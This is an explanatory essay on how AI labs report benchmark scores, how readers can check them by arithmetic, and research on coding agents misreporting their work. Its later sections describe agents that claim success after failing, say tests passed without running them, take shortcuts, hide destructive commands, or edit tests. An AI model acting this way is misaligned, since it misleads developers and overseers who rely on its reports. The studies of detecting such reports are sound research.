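Astra scored 100% on the main ExploitBench test, but OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, so ordinary customers can't get that performance. The version on sale refuses to write even a demonstration attack, although OpenAI planned to loosen this for some users. Testing without safeguards is sensible because it shows how much damage the model could do if they failed. But the score is much too high as a measure of what a security company would get if it bought access to the model.

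On September 4, OpenAI told Forlini that it might withdraw Sol's revised ExploitBench score of 11.5% because it came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Reporting that score conflicts with OpenAI's stated aim of reporting the performance of available models. The later copy of the page returns to 5.5%, but OpenAI defends the higher score in a footnote. It attributes the 5.5% to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, which paying customers would not face, and gives 11.5% as the result at "similar settings" when Sol hit fewer limits. A real customer's result may therefore fall between the two scores.

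Earlier disputes also concerned whether the tested model was the one on sale. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the public version the following April and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI had used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's original chart had included a lower score close to Epoch's. This points to selection of a favourable result, because the higher score was apparently genuine but came from a set-up that customers never received.

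The evidence of deception is much stronger in Meta's case, because it comes from a senior insider's admission rather than an odd number on a launch page. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by publishing results from an internal version. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recounts. "Fudged" could mean anything from choosing the best version for each test to changing scores, so the word alone doesn't show how serious the misconduct was.

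### How many test items?

Reuel and Hardy also criticised OpenAI's documentation of the hallucination benchmark. They found that the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, had "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitted the number of test items.

Without that number, nobody can judge the difference between 4.2% and 2%. On a test of 100 items, it would be about two errors, which could easily be chance, but on a test of 1,000 items it would be 22, which would be hard to explain by chance. The revision also changed the comparison with Sol, which hallucinated about three times as often as Astra under the original rates and nearly five times as often under the revised ones.

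The hallucination benchmark probably measures how often a model makes misleading claims about its own capabilities, not how often it gets facts wrong. This is easy to misunderstand because "hallucination" usually means any false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's launch page lists the benchmark under alignment and mentions a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities. The page also describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to make such claims, which fits their scores of 4.2% and 12.2%.

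OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on factual errors, based on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI warns that these cases are especially difficult and that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The section's text does not give the number of conversations.

OpenAI was more open about the recent version of ExploitBench, and its disclosures help readers judge how much weight to give the score. The test has 20 software flaws, so Sol's rise from 5.5% to 11.5% amounts to little more than one extra flaw per attempt at the whole test. OpenAI adds that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%.

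### Charts that misstate their data

A correct score can still mislead if the chart is drawn wrong. The best-known case is from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* describes a bar chart of SWE-bench Verified scores that printed the correct numbers but gave GPT-5's 52.8% a taller bar than the older o3's 69.1%.

A second chart, of how often the models deceived users in coding tasks, had the opposite fault, with the wrong number printed on a correctly drawn bar. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's printed rate to 16.5%, which matched the height of the original bar, and takes this as a sign of a simple mistake. Both faults look like carelessness, because anyone could spot them by comparing the bars with the labels.

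When OpenAI corrected its SWE-bench chart, it also disclosed that GPT-5's score covered only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 scored 74.9% on those tasks, just above the 74.5% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, it would have scored about 71.5% on the full benchmark, behind Opus 4.1. That is the worst case, and GPT-5 would probably have solved some of them. But a lead of 0.4 points is too small to show which model is better when their scores cover different sets of tasks.

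The EvalEval Coalition notes a complaint in the same week that the charts in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.1 had no error bars, the lines that mark the uncertainty around a score. Leaving them out encourages readers to treat small gaps as real differences, though it doesn't make a score false.

In 2026, a reader of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview found two charts whose labels seemed to be reversed. One was captioned "Dishonesty rate" and gave Mythos Preview the highest value, 80.0%, but its title and context suggested that it showed honesty. The other seemed to show that Mythos Preview hallucinated the most, when the context suggested the opposite. In *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, the reader suspects a labelling error. This is by far the most likely explanation, since a company has no reason to exaggerate its own model's dishonesty. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged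 both charts when the reader asked it to look for problems in the document's charts.

A chart can also be drawn correctly and still be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) charts the model's performance and cost at different reasoning levels. It reports that Opus 5 more than doubles the performance of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on the coding benchmark Frontier-Bench. The methodology note for the Frontier-Bench chart discloses that Anthropic ran the test internally, averaged five attempts per task, and let Opus 4.8 answer when safety filters blocked Opus 5 or Fable 5. Some points on the Opus 5 line therefore include work by Opus 4.8. This would probably lower Opus 5's score, if it changed it at all, so it doesn't suggest that the result was exaggerated. But the note doesn't state how many tasks Opus 4.8 took over.

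Much of the accompanying text gives ratios without the scores behind them. Anthropic says Opus 5 scored three times as high as the next-best model on ARC-AGI-3. That was an impressive lead, but scores of 3% and 1% would give the same ratio. ARC Prize put Opus 5's score at 30.2%, still far below the maximum.

### Corrections with and without notice

Companies should correct wrong scores, and a page that never changes isn't necessarily more accurate than one that does. The problem with the Astra launch was that readers couldn't tell what had changed or why.

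Anthropic handled an error differently when it launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* originally included a chart of cost and performance on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, that made the model look worse than it was because the chart was based on a simpler test method than the company's standard one. Anthropic replaced the chart and added a dated note explaining the error, its direction and the method behind the new chart.

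Schmalbach, a software developer, wrote on his blog that Anthropic had "tampered" with the evidence after people had seen it. He wanted the company to publish the old and new charts together, with both sets of data, the exact change in method and a time-stamped correction. The accusation goes too far, because the new chart matches the method in Sonnet 5's system card. But his request is reasonable. Anthropic's note explains the change, but readers still need a copy of the old chart to see how far the line moved.

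OpenAI also uses dated notices in Astra's system card. On September 22, it said it had revised Astra's HealthBench scores because of a "misconfiguration". The corrected HealthBench Professional score is 64.7, compared with 63.4 on the launch page. The notice doesn't include the old scores or describe the misconfiguration, so other evaluators can't check whether they have made the same mistake.

Both corrections raised the score of the company's own model, as one would expect if companies investigate disappointing results more thoroughly than pleasing ones. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and OpenAI did restore Astra's less flattering hallucination rate.

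Vincent Sunn Chen proposes an industry norm that a company revising a score should report what changed in the assessment. OpenAI's ExploitBench footnote comes close, giving both of Sol's scores and a reason for the difference. The launch page has no such note for the FrontierMath or hallucination scores. Its translations can also disagree. The English version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Claude Fable 5 a FrontierMath score of 87.8%, while the Japanese version gives 90.2%. Epoch AI's published figure of 88% supports the English version, but a reader in Japan would have had no reason to look for it.

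## Which mistakes can a reader find by arithmetic?

The English and Japanese versions of OpenAI's launch page give Claude Fable 5 FrontierMath scores of 87.8% and 90.2%, a difference of exactly one problem. A reader can work this out without the logs because a pass rate is a whole number of solved tasks divided by the number of tasks, so only some percentages are possible.

A reader with only the published numbers and a calculator can find an impossible score, a total that doesn't match its parts, a percentage calculated from the wrong total, or a lead too small to mean much.

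### Possible and impossible scores

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced a method for checking averages in psychology papers. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". In the paper's invented example, 28 people each give a whole-number rating from 1 to 7, and the reported average is 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers can produce 5.19.

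A pass rate is an average too, of ones and zeros. If an agent attempts *N* tasks once each and the published score is *p* per cent to *d* decimal places, there must be a whole number *k* of solved tasks for which

|100*k*/*N* − *p*| ≤ 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ

The right-hand side is the most that rounding can change a number, which is 0.05 points for a score with one decimal place. A reader can run the check by multiplying *p* by *N*/100, rounding to the nearest whole number and converting that count back to a percentage. If the result doesn't round to *p*, no other count will.

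FrontierMath Tier 4 suits the test because Epoch AI gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Two of the tier's 43 problems are public and don't count towards the scores, so *N* is 41 and each problem is worth 2.44 percentage points.

| Published score | Nearest count | That count as a percentage | Possible in one run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 40 | 97.56% | yes |
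| 87.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 36 | 87.80% | yes |
| 83% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 34 | 82.93% | yes |
| 80.5% (Sol, after revision) | 33 | 80.49% | yes |
| 78% (Fable 5.1, after revision) | 32 | 78.05% | yes |
| 85.0% (invented) | 35 | 85.37% | no |

OpenAI cut Fable 5.1's score from 87.8% to 78% on launch day, a drop of four solved problems, while Sol lost one. Every version of these scores is arithmetically possible, so a reader can't use this check to tell which was right.

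The invented 85.0% can't come from a single run of 41 problems, because 34 solved problems give 82.9% and 35 give 85.4%. It could still be a correct average of several runs. With *r* runs, the denominator grows to *r* × *N* and the possible scores move closer together. Six is the smallest number of runs that can produce 85.0%, since 209 successes in 246 attempts come to 84.96%. With 25 runs, the possible scores are less than a tenth of a point apart, so every score with one decimal place is possible.

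A real score fails the same check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the launch page for Sol, lists GPT-5.5 at 72.5% on Tier 4, but 29 of 41 problems is 70.7% and 30 of 41 is 73.2%. Averaging two to six runs doesn't produce 72.5% either. The simplest fit is 29 of 40, so perhaps that evaluation omitted one problem. The other five scores in the row are all possible with 41 problems.

Sol's own score also fails the test. In July, OpenAI printed it as 83%, which is 34 out of 41 correctly rounded. In September, OpenAI printed it as 83.0% on the Astra page, but 34 out of 41 rounds to 82.9%. An average could reach 83.0% only with 20 or more runs. Most likely someone added a zero to an already rounded number, which misleads nobody but is enough to fail the test.

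Readers can also use this calculation to infer test details that the company left out. OpenAI's recent version of ExploitBench has 20 software flaws, so Sol's 5.5% would be 1.1 flaws. If each attempt either passes or fails, ten attempts per flaw is the smallest number that fits the scores. Sol's two scores and Astra's 39.0% would then be 11, 23 and 78 successes out of 200 attempts.

### When a failed check is a false alarm

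The GRIM test catches fewer errors as the number of tasks grows. With 41 tasks, only 42 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages are possible, so a random typing error has about a 4% chance of going unnoticed. With the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the chance is about 50%. (A single run on 500 tasks can't produce a score with an odd last digit, so the 80.9% that led that benchmark in early 2026 must be an average or cover a different number of tasks.) Above 1,000 tasks, the test can't catch any errors in a score with one decimal place.

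A reader can also get the denominator wrong. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) recounts a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic assumed one whole-number rating per participant and found averages that looked impossible. The researchers replied that each participant's score combined two or three ratings. Counting ratings instead of participants gives a larger denominator, which makes some of those averages possible. A reader can make the same mistake with a benchmark score averaged over several runs.

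The preprint recommends stating the result conditionally. For the invented score, that would be "85.0% is inconsistent with a single run on 41 pass-or-fail tasks". The pass-or-fail condition matters because the test doesn't apply to scores that include partial credit, such as the OSWorld 2.0 results that OpenAI labels "partial score".

Numbers that fail these checks are often real errors. Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible average in 36 of the 71 psychology articles they could test. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error, though researchers who share their data may not be typical. The errors ranged from small slips to problems that required extensive corrections in two articles. A failed check shows that something in the description is wrong or missing, but not what the true number is or whether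 anyone meant to mislead.

### Do the parts add up?

Epoch AI says it addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath, and a reader can recompute that figure from its list of changes. FrontierMath originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4, according to Our World in Data.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
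| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 128 | 19 | 147 |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The 147 problems are 42.0% of the original 350, and the remaining totals match the ones Epoch AI publishes. The error rate was lower in Tier 4, which has the hardest problems, than in Tiers 1–3 (about 38% versus 43%).

The number 12 is easy to misread here because 12 Tier 4 problems were corrected, 12 problems were removed altogether, and 12 problems are public.

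Scores for parts of a benchmark should also combine into the score for the whole. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the other 20. That is 7 and 11 problems, or 18 of 48. The result is 37.5%, which rounds to the headline score of 38%.

OpenAI's counts for SWE-Bench Pro also agree with its percentages. Its estimate of "~30%" is a rounded figure between the agents' 27.4% and the engineers' 34.1%, not a third measurement.

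Some correct totals look wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sort false or unsupported claims into four categories with shares of 13.3%, 8.3%, 69.3% and 12.4%, which add up to 103.3%. Rounding can't explain the extra 3.3 points, because rounding four percentages to one decimal place can change their total by at most 0.2 points.

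The four categories contain 45, 28, 235 and 42 claims, which add up to 350, but there were only 339 claims. According to a note under the table, one claim can carry several labels, which accounts for the extra 11. A reader should check whether categories can overlap before reporting the total as an error.

### A percentage of what?

Many misleading percentages are calculated correctly but attributed to the wrong group. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found 82 faulty problems, which is 59.4% of the 138 problems audited but 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark.

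The 59.4% figure is the share of audited problems that were flawed. Without the word "audited", it would refer to all of SWE-bench Verified and imply 297 flawed problems, 215 more than the engineers found.

A reader who has only percentages can multiply them. The audited problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, and 0.594 × 0.276 is 0.164.

Comparing OpenAI's two audits requires the same care, because their best-known figures have different denominators. The first audit's 59.4% is a share of the problems reviewed, while the second's figure of about 30% is a share of the whole benchmark. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that SWE-Bench Pro is the cleaner benchmark.

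| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, by agents | SWE-Bench Pro, by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks found | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of tasks reviewed | 59.4% of 138 | 69.9% of 286 | 87.1% of 286 |
| Share of whole benchmark | 16.4% of 500 | 27.4% of 731 | 34.1% of 731 |

Reviewers found a higher rate of faults in SWE-Bench Pro with either denominator. The comparison is rough because OpenAI picked the tasks for review differently each time and counted weak tests only in the second audit.

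### Could the gap be chance?

A score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Suppose a model would solve a share *p* of all tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains *N* of them chosen at random. Each task gives a 1 with probability *p* and a 0 with probability 1 − *p*. The variance of one result, its average squared distance from *p*, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

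For independent tasks the variances add up, so the number of solved tasks has variance *Np*(1 − *p*). The score is that number divided by *N*, which divides the variance by *N*². The square root of what remains is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true rate:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

The standard error for Sol's 34 of 41 is √(0.829 × 0.171/41), or about 6 points. The true rate will usually be within two standard errors of the score, so Sol's 83% is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 95%. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many problems.

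The standard error formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that solved all 41 problems, but a model that fails 7% of such problems would still solve all 41 about one time in 20.

*N* also has to be the number of separate tasks. With five attempts at each of 41 problems, *N* is still 41, not 205. The extra attempts reduce the effect of luck on each problem, but they provide little information about how the model would do on other problems.

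Two runs can get the same score by solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved 6 of 48 problems. Together they solved eight, so only four problems were solved in both runs. The difference may not be due only to chance, because one run used the ChatGPT web app and the other used Epoch AI's own scaffold.

The standard error of the gap between scores on two different sets of tasks is the square root of the sum of the scores' squared standard errors. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of one set of 28 problems and 55% of another set of 20. These scores have standard errors of 8.2 and 11.1 percentage points, which combine to 13.8. The 30-point gap is 2.2 times that, slightly more than the usual threshold of two, but the formula is only approximate with so few problems. Fisher's exact test, which is based on every possible way of dividing the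 18 solved problems between the two sets, gives a 7% probability of a split at least this uneven by chance. That is above the conventional 5% limit, which is consistent with Epoch AI's judgement that the difference wasn't significant.

When two models attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison usually measures the gap between them more precisely than treating their scores as separate samples. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails contribute to the gap. Suppose two models solve 400 and 385 of the same 500 tasks. Treated as separate samples, the 3-point gap has a standard error of 2.6 points and could easily be chance. If the first model alone solves 25 tasks and the second alone solves 10, the paired standard error is 1.2 points and the gap is convincing. The advantage disappears if the models' successes are unrelated, and the calculation needs task-by-task results, which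 launch pages rarely include.

Sometimes the totals are enough to check whether a difference between two models could be chance. Astra missed one of the 41 Tier 4 problems and Fable 5.1 missed five. If Fable 5.1 also missed Astra's problem, the models differed on four problems, and Astra solved all four. Otherwise they differed on six, and Astra solved five. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved any of those problems, and a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur 12.5% of the time in the first case and 22% in the second. This test is too small to establish that Astra is better at mathematics, though it may well be.

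With Fable 5.1 at 78%, the split would have been 8 to 0 or 9 to 1, with probabilities of 0.8% and 2.1% respectively. OpenAI's temporary revision therefore made a lead that could be chance look statistically significant.

In a published paired comparison, Yang and colleagues tested two ways of detecting false claims on the same 409 reports and found a difference of 12.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.7 to 15.5. The reports contained 2,356 claims, but they kept each report's claims together in the calculation because claims in the same report aren't independent.

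### Checking thousands of papers automatically

Psychologists have automated this kind of arithmetic with a free program called statcheck, which searches a paper for statistical tests and recalculates each p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect). The calculation requires only the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, a number related to sample size. Papers normally print both beside the p-value.

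Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program statcheck on 30,717 articles and checked more than 250,000 p-values. Half of the articles with results the program could read contained at least one p-value that didn't match the reported test statistic and degrees of freedom. One in eight had an error that may have changed the conclusion. These serious errors were more common among results reported as significant. This could mean that researchers check welcome results less carefully, but the program can't show why the errors occurred.

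statcheck allows for rounding, as any such check must. A test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.055, which seems to contradict a paper that reports "p < .05". But the unrounded statistic could be as high as 2.05, which gives 0.0498, so the program accepts the result. It still raises false alarms, for example when researchers have properly adjusted a p-value for running many tests. In a set of 49 articles that people had also checked by hand, statcheck flagged 7.2% of the p-values it could read, while the manual check had found errors in 4.3%.

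The publisher PsychOpen runs statcheck on articles before publication and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies. A leaderboard could check submitted scores the same way. The free software described in scrutiny's *GRIM* already tests percentages as well as averages, but the check would need the number of tasks and runs behind each score.

No such program would have caught the bug in Chen's study of retail agents, where the grader compared the correct answer with itself. The original success rate of 94.3% corresponds to 4,074 of 4,320 runs, which is a possible count. The corrected rate of 65.5% corresponds to 2,830, and the difference is the 1,244 runs whose result changed. Both scores pass the arithmetic check because the harness added up its verdicts correctly each time, even though 1,244 of the original verdicts were wrong.

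## How often do coding agents misreport their own work?

A developer who gives an agent a long coding job often reads only the final report, and the next agent to work on the project may have no other information. Yang and colleagues call a claim in such a report unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't support it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports they sampled. Other published rates range from zero to 78%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

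The definition of an unfaithful claim covers lies, honest mistakes, and claims that may be true but that the agent had no evidence for.

### Two samples from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues took both of their samples from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to log publicly.

The first sample shows what kinds of false claims agents make. It consists of 339 claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Yang and colleagues left out another 56 because the records didn't show what had gone wrong. The challenge and admission make the disputed claim easy to identify, but the sample can't show how common such claims are because it contains only claims of this kind. It also misses false claims that users didn't notice.

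The researchers used the second sample to measure how often agents misreport their work. They picked 500 sessions at random, took one report from each session that contained any, and kept the 435 reports that described work on a task. One author checked each report against the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the result. They found unfaithful claims in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

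With 435 reports, the standard error is about 2.3 points, so the result is compatible with a rate between roughly 33% and 42% for sessions of this kind. The rate could be higher, because the authors counted a report as clean if its only doubtful claims were ones they couldn't settle. It may also not apply to other users, because developers who publish their logs tend to be early adopters and the collection contains no company code.

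Most individual claims were sound, but about one in five was unfaithful (484 of 2,356, calculated from the published percentages) in the 409 reports on which the researchers compared two ways of detecting false claims. Reports contained nearly six claims on average, so if the unfaithful ones had been spread evenly, well over half of the reports would have contained at least one. The unfaithful claims must therefore cluster in certain reports.

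### What the agents got wrong

Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims that agents admitted were wrong. In one case, a user wanted changes added to a pull request (a proposed change that a project's maintainers can review and accept). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the main repository instead of the contributor's separate copy that the pull request tracked. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

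Other claims in this category failed only under certain conditions. An agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The user interface still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect there. In another case, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The agent should have reported the test result and added that nobody had tried the plugin in the real program.

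Agents also misread or misstated what they had observed (13.3% of claims). One agent added four items to a to-do list of six and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when it was actually 10. Another ran a code checker, kept only the line of output that counted the files checked, and reported "All clean", although that line didn't show whether the checker had found errors.

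Wrong quantities like the to-do count made up only 3.2% of the admitted claims. They may be more common in practice, because a user who tries a broken feature will notice the problem at once but may never recount a list. The proportion could also be very different in agent-written research papers, where much of the argument depends on numbers.

In another 8.3% of claims, the evidence was real but was about something else. One agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but on the previous version, and the new one hadn't started. Another agent reported that its fix was already in a pull request, but the maintainers had merged that pull request more than an hour before the fix existed.

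The remaining 12.4% of claims are faulty technical explanations. In one case, a user's audio program played no sound, and a helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. The main agent reported as fact that this component produces a stream without audio. No test had isolated the component from the rest of the program. The agent's replacement code compiled, but this didn't show what had caused the silence.

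Most of these reports also described work the agents had actually done, which makes the false claims harder to spot. A reviewer who asked whether the 225 tests had passed, or whether the live service was healthy, would have correctly been told yes.

### What a correction costs

After a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.29 more user turns, about 35 tool calls and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raise these averages. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, and a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. The recorded time excludes the gaps between an agent's answer and the user's next message, so it doesn't include the time the developer spent reading and thinking.

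Even the miscounted to-do list took several steps to fix. The wrong total was also in the project's status file, so the agent had to recount the items, correct the file and deliver the change.

Some of this effort would have been necessary even after an honest report. In the pull request case, the agent would still have had to send the changes to the right place, but the user wouldn't have had to discover the failure first.

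Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. False reports may not be the main reason, because the users' software was often broken too. These figures exclude false claims that nobody challenged, which caused no trouble at the time but may cause more later.

### Checking reports against the record

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that checks a report before anyone relies on it. It gives the model GPT-6 Astra the report, the trajectory that came before it, and guidance based on the four categories. The model picks out claims it can check, looks for the matching evidence in the trajectory, and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with an excerpt and a reason. The model doesn't receive the user's later complaints or the agent's admissions.

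For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts in this table are calculated from their published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
| Recall (share of unfaithful claims found) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |
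| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

FaithDetector found 132 more unfaithful claims and raised fewer false alarms. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, which the simple prompt missed.

FaithDetector raised some false alarms because its standard of proof was too strict. In one case, an agent reported that installing a project's packages had created a file called "package-lock.json". The file hadn't existed before, the installation succeeded, and installation normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent never checked that the file was there. A developer would probably find many such warnings tiresome, although the same strictness would have caught the push to the wrong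 repository.

The results may make the detector look somewhat better than it is, since Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels could share its errors. The comparison also does not show how much the four categories contributed, because the two methods differed in other ways, such as the form of the answer.

If the detector were used to train agents, they might also learn to write claims that it misses, or reports too vague to check. Yang and colleagues suggest testing any scoring system to make sure it scores an accurate report above both an overstated report and an overly cautious report of the same work.

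### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, including those in SWE-chat. The study used a model to find 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. This was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (26.95%).

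The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of reports. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 per 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues checked only one report per session and found 37 unfaithful reports per 100 sessions. The two collections overlap only partly, but the difference suggests that developers miss many false claims or don't complain about them.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of such episodes fell, while the share that involved inaccurate reports grew. This doesn't show that agents became less honest, because inaccurate reports could still have become less frequent overall. Command-line sessions also became more common over time, and inaccurate reports occurred in 26.66% of episodes with command-line agents, compared with 20.36% of those with agents inside a code editor. Within each group, the growth in that share wasn't statistically significant.

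Tang and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. AI developers can easily reward an agent for code that passes its tests or a message that sounds finished, but honest reporting is harder to measure. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers couldn't test it because they only observed agents in use.

In the episodes that were visibly resolved, agents corrected themselves without prompting only 3% of the time and after the developer objected 91% of the time. These figures understate how often agents catch and fix their own mistakes, because the study included an episode only if a developer complained.

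### Claiming success after failing

An automatic grader makes it easier to count runs in which an agent claims success but the grader records a failure. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for such runs. The largest set was 9,876 public trajectories from τ²-bench, where eight models handled customer-service tasks. The last column below shows the results recalculated as a share of all runs.

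| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failed runs | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

Agents that failed an airline or retail task claimed success nearly half the time, but only about one in ten conversations included a false claim of success. In telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the phone, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain with such a check and had just 15 false successes.

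False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. In the runs that Advani inspected, Qwen's reasoning tended to include arguments that an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

Software assigned these labels by searching each closing message for phrases such as "successfully". People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. However, each label comes from comparing the agent's wording with a verdict on the whole task, so an agent that truthfully reports a completed refund but forgets a second request could count as a false success. So could an agent that did the job properly but was marked as failing because of a faulty task or grader.

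Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem of wording. Its coding agents operate simulated apps, such as email and shopping, then record either "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. This rate comes from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and it excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything.

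Advani found that language models were poor at detecting false success. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best of five models, with the best of several prompts, scored 0.64 on τ²-bench. The models seemed to take confident closing messages at face value. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83. If a person reviewed the 10% of runs each detector rated most suspicious, the classifier would catch 72% of the false successes and the best model would catch 13%, though half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

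FaithDetector's much better results don't necessarily contradict this. Advani tested older models, the strongest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked whether the whole task was complete. FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra and compares one claim at a time with the record. The newer model probably explains much of the difference, since Astra found 60% of unfaithful claims even with the simple prompt.

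### Tests with a planted temptation

Researchers can also test agents on tasks designed to make a false report tempting. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave agents small code repositories, each with a right way to do the job, a shortcut that only made the job look finished, and a hidden check. Fourteen combinations of model and scaffold each attempted six scenarios three times.

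Agents rarely took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. Most of the 14 combinations never did so in 12 runs, while Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, did it twice. But 12 runs is a very small sample, and an agent that did this 20% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of showing no cases.

Parikh also compared each final message with the log of commands, looking for three faults: a claim that tests had passed when the agent hadn't run any, a destructive command that the agent didn't mention, and file changes with almost no explanation. Gemini CLI's messages had one of these faults in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code's in 2 of 18. Most of the other agents had none.

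The agents did worse when the user was wrong. In two of the scenarios, the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex always went along without mentioning the contradiction, and Claude Code never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning it in three of six replies with Gemini CLI and in all six with another scaffold, so a model's honesty can depend on the software around it.

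The wording of the instructions matters too. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran a pilot in which a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had to fix code whose tests contradicted each other, so no honest solution could pass them all. There were 12 runs with each of three sets of instructions:

- When the instructions didn't forbid editing the tests, the model edited the contradictory test in nine runs, reported the job as done, and disclosed the edit each time. In the other three it reported that the job wasn't done.
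- When they forbade editing and told the model to speak up if the tests couldn't all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs.
- When they kept the ban but dropped the request to speak up, it reported the job as done in four runs and disclosed the problem in each. In the other eight it reported that the job wasn't done.

The model never hid a failure in 36 runs, which puts the true rate below about 8% in this set-up. Its reports were honest, but a reviewer who looked only at its actions would have counted the nine edited tests as deception.

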